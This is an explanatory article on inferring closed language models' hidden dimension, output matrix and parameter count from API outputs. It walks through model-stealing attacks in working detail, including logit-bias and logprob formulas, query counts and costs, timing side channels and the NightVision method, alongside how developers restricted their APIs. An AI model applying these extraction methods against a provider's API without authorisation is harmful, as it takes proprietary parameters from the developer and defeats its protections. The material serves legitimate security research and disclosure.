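# Inferring the architecture and size of closed AI models from API behavior

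## What an API reveals about the model behind it

The developer of a closed language model sells access to it but keeps its parameters private. Parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Anyone can download and count the parameters of an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model use it through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends text to the developer's computers, which run the model and return a reply.

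Developers of closed models publish little about them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a model in the style of the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data, then tuned it with human feedback. The report gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", the hardware, the amount of training computation, how the dataset was built or the training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Google's 2023 paper on PaLM-2 likewise states that "details of [the] model size and architecture are withheld from external publication", as quoted in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

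Researchers and customers both have practical reasons to want these facts. A researcher who compares two models would like to know whether the better score came from a bigger model or from better training. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) argue in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that customers can use the information an API gives away to detect when a provider changes its model without telling them.

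### The path of a request

*GPT-5.5*, a documentation page from Cloudflare, a cloud company that offers other firms' models, reproduces a call to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 24 April 2026. The request contains only the question "What are the three laws of thermodynamics?"

A tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The full set of tokens is called the vocabulary, and GPT-4's has about 100,000 entries according to Carlini and colleagues. The question has seven words and a question mark, but the response reports 15 prompt tokens. The extra tokens probably come from markers that the API puts around each message to show whose turn it is. In an example on OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the two-token message "Hello!" counts as nine tokens. If "thermodynamics"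 is a single token, there are seven extra tokens in both cases.

The model then processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer based on the preceding tokens. The vector's length is called the hidden dimension, width or embedding size. In Meta's open-weight LLaMA models, it ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

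At the end of the stack, the output matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Write h for the vector, d for its length, v for the size of the vocabulary and W for the output matrix, which has v rows and d columns. The scores, or logits, are ℓ = Wh. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

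A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability. In an illustrative example from OpenAI, a model answers a greeting with "Hello", which has a logprob of −0.317, and the runner-up is "Hi" at −1.319. These correspond to probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, so the gap between two logprobs, here 1.00, equals the gap between their logits. Logprobs therefore reveal the logits up to one shared constant. Logits computed from d numbers can vary in at most d independent ways, and attacks on the hidden dimension exploit this limit.

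The system then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, and some APIs let the customer influence the draw. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. At temperature zero the system should always pick the most probable token, but repeated answers sometimes differ. Logit bias lets the customer add a number, between −100 and 100 in OpenAI's API, to the logits of chosen tokens. Support for these controls varies by model.

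The new token is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one, until it generates a marker that ends the answer. This stage is called decode. If the customer asks for streaming, the API sends the answer in pieces as the model produces it. The customer can then measure the wait for the first piece, called the time to first token, and how fast the rest arrives.

### How the model runs on the developer's servers

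Speed and cost depend on more than the number of parameters, which complicates every attempt to work back from them to a size.

The largest complication is the difference between dense models and mixtures of experts. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. A model's total parameters are all its weights, and its active parameters are those used for any one token. The two numbers are equal in a dense model but can differ greatly in an MoE. For example, a model with 800 billion parameters in its experts that sends each token through one expert in sixteen uses only 50 billion of those parameters at a time. A claim about a closed model's parameter count means little unless it specifies whether the count is total or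 active.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, for instance using 8 bits per weight instead of the 16 used in training. This halves the memory they occupy and usually makes the model faster, with some loss of accuracy. Through an API, a quantized model can look like a smaller one.

Batching processes many users' requests together on the same hardware, which makes each answer cheaper for the developer. It also makes the speed one customer measures depend partly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

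Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. The KV cache (for "keys" and "values") stores the attention state of tokens the model has already processed, so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. With prompt caching, when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored state and skips that part of the prefill.

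In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step. Predictable passages come out faster because the large model accepts more of the drafted tokens.

### What comes back besides the text

Along with the laws, the reply to the thermodynamics question included the exact model version (gpt-5.5-2026-04-23), the reason the text stopped, and the token counts. The exchange used 15 prompt tokens, none of them cached, and 291 completion tokens. The completion tokens included 32 reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working towards an answer. These are billed but not shown in the reply. At Cloudflare's listed prices of 5 dollars per million input tokens and 30 dollars per million output tokens, the exchange cost about 0.9 cents.

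The response contained no logprobs, but none had been requested. As of October 2026, OpenAI still documents an option that returns logprobs for up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position, but notes that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. Anthropic's Claude API reference page, *Crear un mensaje*, lists separate counts for input, output and thinking tokens and for tokens written to and read from the cache, but no field for logprobs.

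A customer can also time the responses, check the prices, and repeat any query as often as the budget allows. The table lists what each of these observations may reveal about the model.

| What a customer can observe | Hidden fact it may reveal | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of many tokens, over many prompts | Hidden dimension; the output matrix, up to a linear transformation | Exact recovery |
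| Token counts for chosen texts | Tokenizer, and sometimes the model family that shares it | Direct comparison with known tokenizers |
| Tokens per second during decode | Active parameters, mixed up with quantization, batching and hardware | Calibrated estimate from a timing signal |
| Price per million tokens | Active parameters, by way of the cost of serving | Calibrated estimate |
| Correct answers about obscure facts | Total parameters | Calibrated estimate |
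| Time to first token on repeated prompts | Prompt caching, and which users share a cache | Side channel |
| Uneven pace of a streamed answer | Speculative decoding | Side channel |
| Different answers at temperature zero | Batching and numerical effects, perhaps an MoE | Side channel |
| Drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts | Which model is answering, and when the provider changed it | Statistical comparison over time |

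An API's speed and price help estimate a model's active parameters, while the facts the model has memorized help estimate its total parameters. Two methods can therefore give very different sizes for the same mixture-of-experts (MoE) model without either being wrong.

Anyone with enough logprobs can calculate a model's hidden dimension exactly, without guessing how the developer trained the model or what hardware it runs on. Carlini and colleagues used this method to confirm that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. The method assumes that the model ends in an ordinary output matrix, which Finlayson and colleagues reasonably call a conservative assumption. Its main limit is that it covers only a small part of the model. The output matrix of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights, roughly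 2% of the total. Hidden dimension tends to increase with total size but does not determine it.

A calibrated estimate starts from a calibration set of open-weight models whose sizes are known. The researcher measures a property of each model, such as a test score, fits a curve relating it to size, and uses the curve to estimate the closed model's size from the same measurement. Carlini and colleagues mention an early attempt in 2021, in which Gao used scores on published benchmarks. The estimate should come with a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value for a new model with a stated probability. The interval is reliable only if the closed model resembles the open ones. If the closed model's developer trains models better than the developers of the calibration models do, an estimate from benchmark scores will be too high, and more queries will not correct it.

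A side channel leaks information through the way a system runs rather than through the answer the developer means to return. Timing is the obvious example, though Carlini and colleagues excluded it by limiting their attacker to the prompt and the reply. Developers defend against some side channels. By default, OpenAI adds random characters to the pieces of a streamed answer so that their sizes reveal less to someone watching the network. Side channels mostly reveal how a model is served, and this information can go out of date whenever the developer reconfigures its servers. Generation speed belongs to two of these categories, since it is a timing signal that researchers convert into a parameter count by calibration, and it has the weaknesses of both.

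### Model stealing before 2024

Researchers were reconstructing models from their API outputs before large language models existed. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models in their own accounts as targets. The simplest target was logistic regression, which returns a confidence value 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + β))) for an input x of d numbers. Inverting that formula turns each query into a linear equation in the secret parameters w and β, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover them. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The attacks still worked when confidence values were hidden, but needed up to a hundred times more queries. Later work targeted neural networks that use the ReLU function, max(x, 0), which makes their output piecewise linear, with kinks where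 the pieces meet. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) searched for the kinks, measured how the slope changed at each one, and used those changes to work out the weights one layer at a time. They recovered a network of 100,000 parameters with about three million queries in under an hour, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) extended the approach to 1.2 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues explained in their 2024 paper why these attacks do not work on large language models. The ReLU attacks depend on changing an input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with tokens. Language models also use other activation functions, and they contain attention and normalization layers that the attacks cannot handle. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network previously extracted, and their APIs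 return numbers of limited precision.

This line of work has continued, but it is still far from language models. The 2020 attack needed to know the number and width of the layers in advance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement for fully connected ReLU networks. The method tries layer widths from one upwards and looks for telltale patterns in the partly recovered weights. A guess that is too large by k, for example, leaves exactly k zeros at the end of the next layer's weight vectors. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers attention, but in a simplified setting that its authors say has no immediate implications. The 2024 attack that worked on production language models started from the other end of the network, with the output matrix.

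## Recovering the hidden dimension from output probabilities

Around the start of 2024, two groups independently found how to calculate a model's hidden dimension from logprobs. Carlini and colleagues treated this as an attack and disclosed it to the companies whose APIs were vulnerable before publishing. Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could learn from the same information. Both groups used the same mathematics, mostly introductory linear algebra.

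### Why the width shows in the outputs

A model with a vocabulary of v tokens produces a vector of v logits for every prompt. This vector is ℓ = Wh, a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the d numbers in h as the weights. The columns are the same for every prompt, so all the logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, and d is far smaller than v.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens, a hidden dimension of 2, and an output matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give the following results.

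| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 5) |

A customer who sees only the right-hand column can notice that C is the sum of A and B. Any further output will also be a weighted sum of A and B, because the third logit always equals the first plus the second, and the fourth always equals twice the first minus the second. This model can never produce the logits (1, 2, 3, 4). Two fixed rules on four logits leave two degrees of freedom, which is the hidden dimension.

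In general, if the logits from n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Every column of Q is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so the rank of Q is at most d.

If W and H both have rank d, then Q = WH also has rank d. Suppose Qc = 0 for some vector c. Then W(Hc) = 0, and because W has rank d, Wx = 0 only when x = 0, so Hc = 0. Conversely, if Hc = 0, then Qc = 0. Any set of columns of Q is therefore independent exactly when the matching columns of H are, so Q has the same rank as H, which is d.

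Both assumptions are mild. H has rank d if the customer sends at least d prompts and their hidden vectors do not all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. W would have a lower rank only if one of its columns were an exact linear combination of the others.

Logprobs differ from logits by a constant that is the same for every token but changes from prompt to prompt, which could add a spurious dimension. Subtracting each output's average removes the constant, so the adjusted outputs again span at most d dimensions.

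### Reading the rank from noisy numbers

Computers round numbers, so the columns usually don't cancel exactly. If the last logit for prompt C comes back as 5.01 instead of 5, C no longer equals A plus B, and the strict rank of the three outputs is three.

Singular values solve this problem. They measure how far the columns of a matrix extend along a set of perpendicular directions, from longest to shortest, and the number of non-zero values is the rank. For the toy outputs with the rounding error, they are 12.49, 2.86 and 0.0024. The first is about 4 times the second, and the second is about 1,200 times the third. The largest multiplicative gap comes after the second value, so the hidden dimension is 2.

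Carlini and colleagues illustrated the procedure on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. Each additional output adds another large singular value until there are 2,048 outputs, after which the count stops growing, so fewer outputs don't reveal the width. The customer does not need logits for the whole vocabulary, since those of slightly more than d tokens have the same rank.

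They tested the method on six open models with known widths. The margins are the ones they reported.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six estimates are within one of the true hidden dimension. To understand the larger error on GPT-2 Small, the researchers examined its hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts and found that they span only 757 directions at the model's default precision. At 64-bit precision they span all 768, but the smallest dozen or so singular values are far below the rest. The method therefore counts the directions a model uses, and it underestimates the width of a model that doesn't use all of them.

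The attack can underestimate the hidden dimension without any sign of error in its output. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64 whose internal signal passed through a narrow nonlinear layer. The attack returned a width of 40, with a clean gap. The GPT-2 Small result suggests that the shortfall in real models is small, although that is one model out of six.

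Noise is less of a problem for recovering the width. Carlini's team stored LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight and recovered the same dimension from the same number of queries each time. Khilar added random noise to the logits of another 64-dimensional toy model. When the noise was about as large as the logits, the gap that reveals the dimension shrank from a factor of about 25,000 to 2.6 but stayed in the correct position.

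The singular values can also show whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the two common methods for rescaling the hidden vector just before the output matrix, as most models do. LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's mean, which confines it to d − 1 dimensions, and then usually adds a learned offset that hides the missing dimension. Subtracting the average of all collected outputs removes the offset, and the measured rank falls by one. RMSNorm produces no such drop. Carlini's team saw the drop in OpenAI's ada and babbage, as expected for descendants of GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm.

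### Rebuilding the logits from five logprobs

Carlini's team knew of no production API that returned a full set of logits. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most probable tokens and accepted a logit bias on up to 300 tokens. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct the full set of logits.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, had already shown how to recover the gaps between logits using logit bias alone. At temperature zero, they raised the bias on one token until the model output it instead of the most probable token. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. They found it by binary search, which takes many queries per token. They used the logits to reconstruct hidden prompts, not to measure the hidden dimension.

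Logprobs make the job much cheaper. Pick a reference token R, for instance the most probable one, and send the prompt with a large bias B on some other token i. Both tokens now appear in the top five. Let S be the sum that the softmax divides by after the bias. The two logprobs returned are

y_i = ℓ_i + B − log S

y_R = ℓ_R − log S

S is unknown, but it is the same in both lines. Subtracting the first line from the second removes it:

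y_R − y_i = ℓ_R − ℓ_i − B

ℓ_R − ℓ_i = y_R − y_i + B

In the toy model, prompt A gives the third token a logit of 3 and the first token a logit of 1. With the third token as R, adding a bias of B = 10 to the first token raises its logit to 11. The returned logprobs then differ by y_R − y_i = 3 − 11 = −8, and adding B gives the true gap of 2. Carlini and colleagues print this formula with −B, which would give −18 here and is apparently a slip. Finlayson and colleagues use +B.

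Each response contains five logprobs, one of which is always R, so each query reveals four new logits. A full output over a 100,000-token vocabulary therefore takes 25,000 queries. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, collecting 4,096 full outputs takes about 102 million queries, which Finlayson's team priced at $512 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. Learning only the hidden dimension requires logits for slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt. Using 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens per prompt leaves a safe margin and takes 6.25 million queries to collect 25 million logits.

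gpt-3.5-turbo added 7 overhead tokens to every request, so a minimal query of one prompt token and one answer token used nine tokens and revealed four logits. Carlini's team spread that overhead over more logits by biasing one token strongly enough that the model repeated it many times, and read four new logits at each repetition. Each repetition lengthens the text, so it also counts as a new prompt. Finlayson's team found that OpenAI's API returned slightly different probabilities for the same query, and the extra queries needed to account for this variation raised their estimate to about 133,000 queries per full output.

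The method survives with much less information than five logprobs. Suppose the API returns only the top token's logprob and allows a bias of only 0 or −1. Lowering token t by 1 makes the top token slightly more probable, and the size of the change depends on t's probability p. If y and y′ are the top token's logprobs before and after,

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Without logprobs, the attacker can still bias many tokens at once so that each is about equally likely to be chosen. Each answer then shows that the chosen token's biased logit is higher than all the others, which is more informative than testing tokens one by one. Carlini and colleagues measured how many bits of the true logits each approach recovered. The last column multiplies their query counts by a 100,000-token vocabulary.

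| What the API offers | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries per full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs and logit bias | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| One logprob and a bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Logit bias only, many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |
| Logit bias only, binary search | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |

Hiding the logprobs therefore makes the attack about 15 times more expensive but does not stop it. All four approaches need logit bias.

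### Results on OpenAI's models in 2024

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini's team ran the attack on five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024, all of which are now old.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries for the width | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 |
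| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | under 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | under 40 million | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right. It had never disclosed the first three widths, but it had since retired those models and did not object to the researchers publishing the widths. It asked them not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo numbers. The developer itself compared the results with the true values, which is a better check than most methods for probing closed models have had.

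Finlayson's team had no such arrangement and published their estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. They first checked their procedure on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped at exactly the model's width each time. Between 1 and 19 February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

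They took this to mean a hidden dimension of 4,096, partly because designers have traditionally used powers of two, and 4,096 is 2¹². They also pointed out that errors can only raise the count. A corrupted output lies outside the model's subspace and adds one dimension, so 504 corrupted outputs would make a 4,096-dimensional model look 4,600 wide.

The argument from errors holds only if about one output in twelve was corrupted, each in a different way. The convention of using powers of two is weaker support, because babbage-002 (1,536), GPT-2 XL (1,600) and two of the four LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656) have widths that are not powers of two. The measured range also includes another conventional-looking number, 4,608, which is nine times 512. The safest conclusion is the one the researchers state first, that the width is at most about 4,650, though their guess of 4,096 is plausible. The number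 that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini's team could help settle the matter, but it is private and belongs to slightly different versions of the model.

### Recovering the output matrix, and stopping there

The attacker can also recover the output matrix W from the same outputs, up to an unknown linear transformation. The singular value decomposition factors the collected logits as Q = UΣVᵀ. Since Q also equals WH, multiplying both expressions on the right by V gives UΣ = W(HV). The attacker can compute UΣ, so they know WG, where G = HV is an unknown d × d matrix.

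More queries cannot fully determine G. In the toy model, halving the first column of W and doubling the first number in every hidden vector leaves the logits unchanged. For prompt A, the hidden vector becomes (2, 2), the first column becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), and the logits are still (1, 2, 3, 0). A developer could rewrite the model's earlier layers to produce the doubled numbers, and customers would still get the same outputs.

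To judge the recovered matrices, Carlini and colleagues found the best-fitting G and measured the remaining error. It ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006 on the six open models, compared with 0.02 for a matrix of random starting weights. They also extracted the full matrices of ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. In one sentence of the paper, they write that the full extraction succeeded on all five OpenAI models, but their results table marks it as not carried out on the other three. They estimated that it would cost $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

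An attacker can narrow the ambiguity by using the rescaling step before the output matrix W. This step gives all hidden vectors the same length, so they lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid determines W up to a rotation. For a model of width d, the fit needs about d²/2 outputs, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of d. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) fitted the ellipsoid of a one-million-parameter model with a width of 64, but judged the method infeasible at production scale.

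Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that the logprobs of d + 1 tokens are enough to determine the hidden vector up to a linear transformation, the same degree to which the matrix can be recovered. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this means collecting about 4,600 logprobs instead of 100,277. Needing fewer logprobs per token let them follow a model's output over many tokens and work out the hidden prompt behind it. On Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 51% of prompts word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

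The attack does not extend to the layer below, even if the attacker knows the hidden vectors that layer outputs. It works on the output matrix because that matrix turns a short vector into a very long one, which contains far more numbers than it has degrees of freedom. Each layer below takes in d numbers and returns d numbers, so there is no such surplus. The layers are also nonlinear, so their outputs are not linear combinations of a fixed set of columns. Carlini's team saw no obvious way past these obstacles and invited others to look for one.

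Khilar argues that much of what lies below the output matrix cannot be recovered by any method, because many different layers produce identical outputs. He built a toy layer with 32 internal units under an output matrix of width 64, and could alter 1,792 of the 2,048 weights on its input side (87.5%) without changing any output. He could also add a pair of units that cancelled each other, so that two layers of different sizes behaved identically. The number of free weights depends heavily on the toy's design. Its inputs occupied only 8 of the 64 available directions, and weights that act on the other 56 have no effect, which accounts for exactly 87.5% of the weights. If real models fill their width as fully as GPT-2 Small does, far fewer weights would be free in this way. The cancelling pair works however many directions the inputs fill, so even someone who could see every output could not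 be sure how many units a layer contains. Khilar leaves open whether a proof for realistic architectures is possible.

### From width to parameter count

For a dense model, the link between width and size is easy to write down. In the classic Transformer design, each layer has an attention block with four d × d matrices and a feed-forward block with two matrices of size d × 4d. That makes 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights per layer. With L layers, and leaving out the token embeddings and the output matrix,

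P ≈ 12Ld²

For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the depth of LLaMA 7B, this gives 6.4 billion parameters, and the embeddings bring the total close to 7 billion. Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 had about that many.

Every step of this inference adds some error. The formula requires the number of layers, L, which cannot be determined from the rank of the outputs, and a model with twice the layers at the same width has nearly twice the weights. Finlayson's team argues that models that are unusually narrow or wide for their size often perform worse, so designers tend to increase depth and width together. The open models in the 2024 tests fit this pattern. Pythia-1.4B has a width of 2,048, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B have 4,096, and LLaMA 65B has 8,192. Doubling the width multiplies the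 size by about 5 between the two Pythia models and about 9 between the two LLaMA models, compared with 4 if the depth stayed fixed. This pattern reflects how people have built models so far, and a developer is free to depart from it.

An error in the width also causes a larger relative error in the estimated parameter count, because the count scales with the square of the width. If the true width of gpt-3.5-turbo were 4,608 instead of 4,096, the estimate at the same depth would rise by 27%, from 7 billion to about 9 billion parameters.

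The hidden dimension d can't be used to estimate the parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. Every expert in a layer reads and returns a vector of length d, so adding experts doesn't change the size of the output matrix. Replacing each feed-forward block in the 32-layer model above with eight experts of the same size brings the model to about 37 billion parameters, and using 64 experts brings it to about 277 billion, but the rank of its outputs stays at 4,096.

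The active parameter count is safer to estimate than the total, but it is not fixed either. The eight-expert model uses 6.4 billion parameters per token if it sends each token through one expert, and 10.7 billion if it sends each token through two. The experts can also be larger or smaller than a dense model's feed-forward block. For this reason, Finlayson's team applied the 7 billion estimate only to active parameters and noted that the actual count might be much higher. Their estimate implies that gpt-3.5-turbo probably needed little compute per token, but it does not show how much the model could store.

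### Newer models and stricter APIs

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini's team told them about the attack, so it no longer works as described. Developers can also distort the measurement without removing API features. Carlini's team padded the outputs of GPT-2 Small so that its hidden dimension appeared to be 1,024, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits so that their rank is misleading.

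Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, asked whether the width can still be found when an API offers no logit bias and returns only the logprob of the token the model has just written. Their method, NightVision, cannot steer the model toward chosen tokens, so it collects the logprobs of whatever tokens the model happens to produce. This makes the matrix Q hard to fill, because it needs the same tokens in every column.

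The researchers therefore look for prompts that spread the model's next-token probabilities over many tokens. Strings unlike its training text work well, such as mixtures of Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols. They set the temperature to 2, which flattens the probabilities further, and sample each prompt repeatedly. They discard prompts that cover too little of the vocabulary, then keep only the tokens that appeared at least once under every remaining prompt. If more than d tokens and more than d prompts remain, the logprobs fill a complete table whose rank reflects the hidden dimension.

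The measurements are noisier than those from 2024, and the largest gap no longer stands out, so NightVision looks for the bend where the large values give way to a flat tail. It rounds the result to a multiple of 128 because the widths of deployed models are nearly always multiples of 128. On 32 open models, its width estimates were off by 23% on average. It found the exact width of 4 models and came within 10% on 12. On the mixture-of-experts models, the average error was 9%. The size of a dense model at a given depth grows with the square of its width, so overestimating the width by 23% overestimates the size by about 50%. A separate timing step estimates the depth and the parameter count, with an average error of about 53% for models of three billion parameters or more.

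Cost limits the method's use in practice. If a model chose every token with equal probability, the number of samples would grow roughly as v × n × ln n for a vocabulary of v tokens and n prompts, or about 3.4 billion for a 100,000-token vocabulary and 4,096 prompts. Real models' token probabilities are far less even, and Ellis and colleagues find that models with billions of parameters require more than 200 billion tokens. If most of those were output tokens at the $30 per million that Cloudflare lists for GPT-5.5, an estimate would cost around $6 million. By comparison, Carlini's team paid $1 in 2024 for the exact width of ada.

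## How developers restricted logprobs, logit bias and sampling controls

In 2023, the year before researchers published these attacks, OpenAI began withdrawing the outputs that the attacks rely on. Its most capable models no longer return logprobs at all. Only the changes that OpenAI and Google made in early 2024 have a documented link to model extraction.

### The changes of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's API once had an option called echo, which repeated the prompt in the reply. A customer who combined it with logprobs received probabilities for every position in the prompt as well as for the answer, so one long prompt produced many outputs. In 2023 OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two options, though each still worked alone. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a common type of defense but report no explanation from OpenAI.

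The change only slowed extraction, because Carlini's team could still bias the model to repeat one token. On gpt-3.5-turbo, 50 repetitions would reduce the tokens needed per logit from 2.25 to 0.29.

Carlini and colleagues discovered the attack in 2020, according to their blog post. After they disclosed it, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, but the paper doesn't describe the changes. OpenAI's customers noticed its change within days. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user dated it to 3 March 2024. Logit bias still influenced the model's choice of token but no longer altered the logprobs in the reply. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user put the change at about 4 March and noticed that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs per position instead of five. According to the README for code that tests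 the attack, copied on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the code stopped working on OpenAI's API after 3 March.

Separating the logit bias from the reported logprobs blocks the cheap attack. Before the change, a customer could push any four obscure tokens into the top five and read their logprobs. Now the API lists the tokens that were most probable before the bias, so every query with the same prompt returns the same 20 logprobs. Measuring a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes more than 4,096 logprobs per prompt. The change works only if the API also hides the true logprob of an improbable token that the customer has forced the model to write. Otherwise, each query would still reveal one logit.

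### Restrictions on reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with fewer controls. One user reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that requests for logprobs from the first GPT-5 models returned an error stating that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models". Another reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that gpt-5-nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. A third user found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted temperature, logit bias and top-p but did not support logprobs. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. Since gpt-5-chat-latest had no setting for reasoning effort, the explanation in the error message does not seem to apply to it.

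Some of the controls came back with GPT-5.1, which let customers set the reasoning effort to "none". Forum users received logprobs from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives per position failed on the last three. These failures look like bugs, because the API returned a generic server error instead of a refusal. A later test on GPT-5.4 returned all 20 logprobs, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed.

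OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* currently requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from requests at any reasoning effort other than "none". GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they never accept these settings. The table shows OpenAI's controls as of autumn 2026. The entries for the GPT-5 models come from users' tests and the rest from OpenAI's documentation.

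| OpenAI models | Released | Logprobs | Temperature and top-p | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | No | No | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | Only at effort "none" | Only at effort "none" | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | November 2025 to March 2026 | At effort "none", with errors | At effort "none" | Not tested |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | No | GPT-5 nano accepts only temperature 1 | Not tested |
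| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 2024 to 2025 | Up to 20 per position | Yes | −100 to 100 |

Restrictions on logit bias are the hardest to determine, because OpenAI's API reference still describes the control but does not list the models that accept it. OpenAI maintains a help article on using it to block words. The API reference marks the seed parameter, a sampling control that made repeated answers more consistent, as deprecated.

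OpenAI is also retiring the models that researchers measured in 2024. It plans to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, whose width it had confirmed privately to Carlini's team, on 28 September 2026, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which Finlayson's team measured, on 23 October 2026. Once these models are offline, nobody can repeat the measurements.

Other developers also limit logprobs. Anthropic does not document a logprobs option for Claude. In the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reply confirmed that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. This limit may not apply to Google's own interface.

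OpenAI has not explained its restrictions on reasoning models, and protection against extraction is only one possible reason. A reasoning model's answer depends on hidden text, which makes its logprobs harder for customers to interpret, and a developer may prefer to support only the sampling settings it has tested. OpenAI still offers logprobs on its smaller GPT-6 models, which suggests that it does not consider logprobs dangerous in themselves. In principle, NightVision can still be used on those models, though its cost is the main obstacle.

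### Eight proposed defenses

Carlini and colleagues listed eight ways to stop or slow the attack, and Finlayson and colleagues discussed some of them independently.

All the attacks published in 2024 need logit bias, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. If developers removed it, customers would lose a tool for blocking unwanted words, forcing answers into a fixed format and imitating the effects of fine-tuning.

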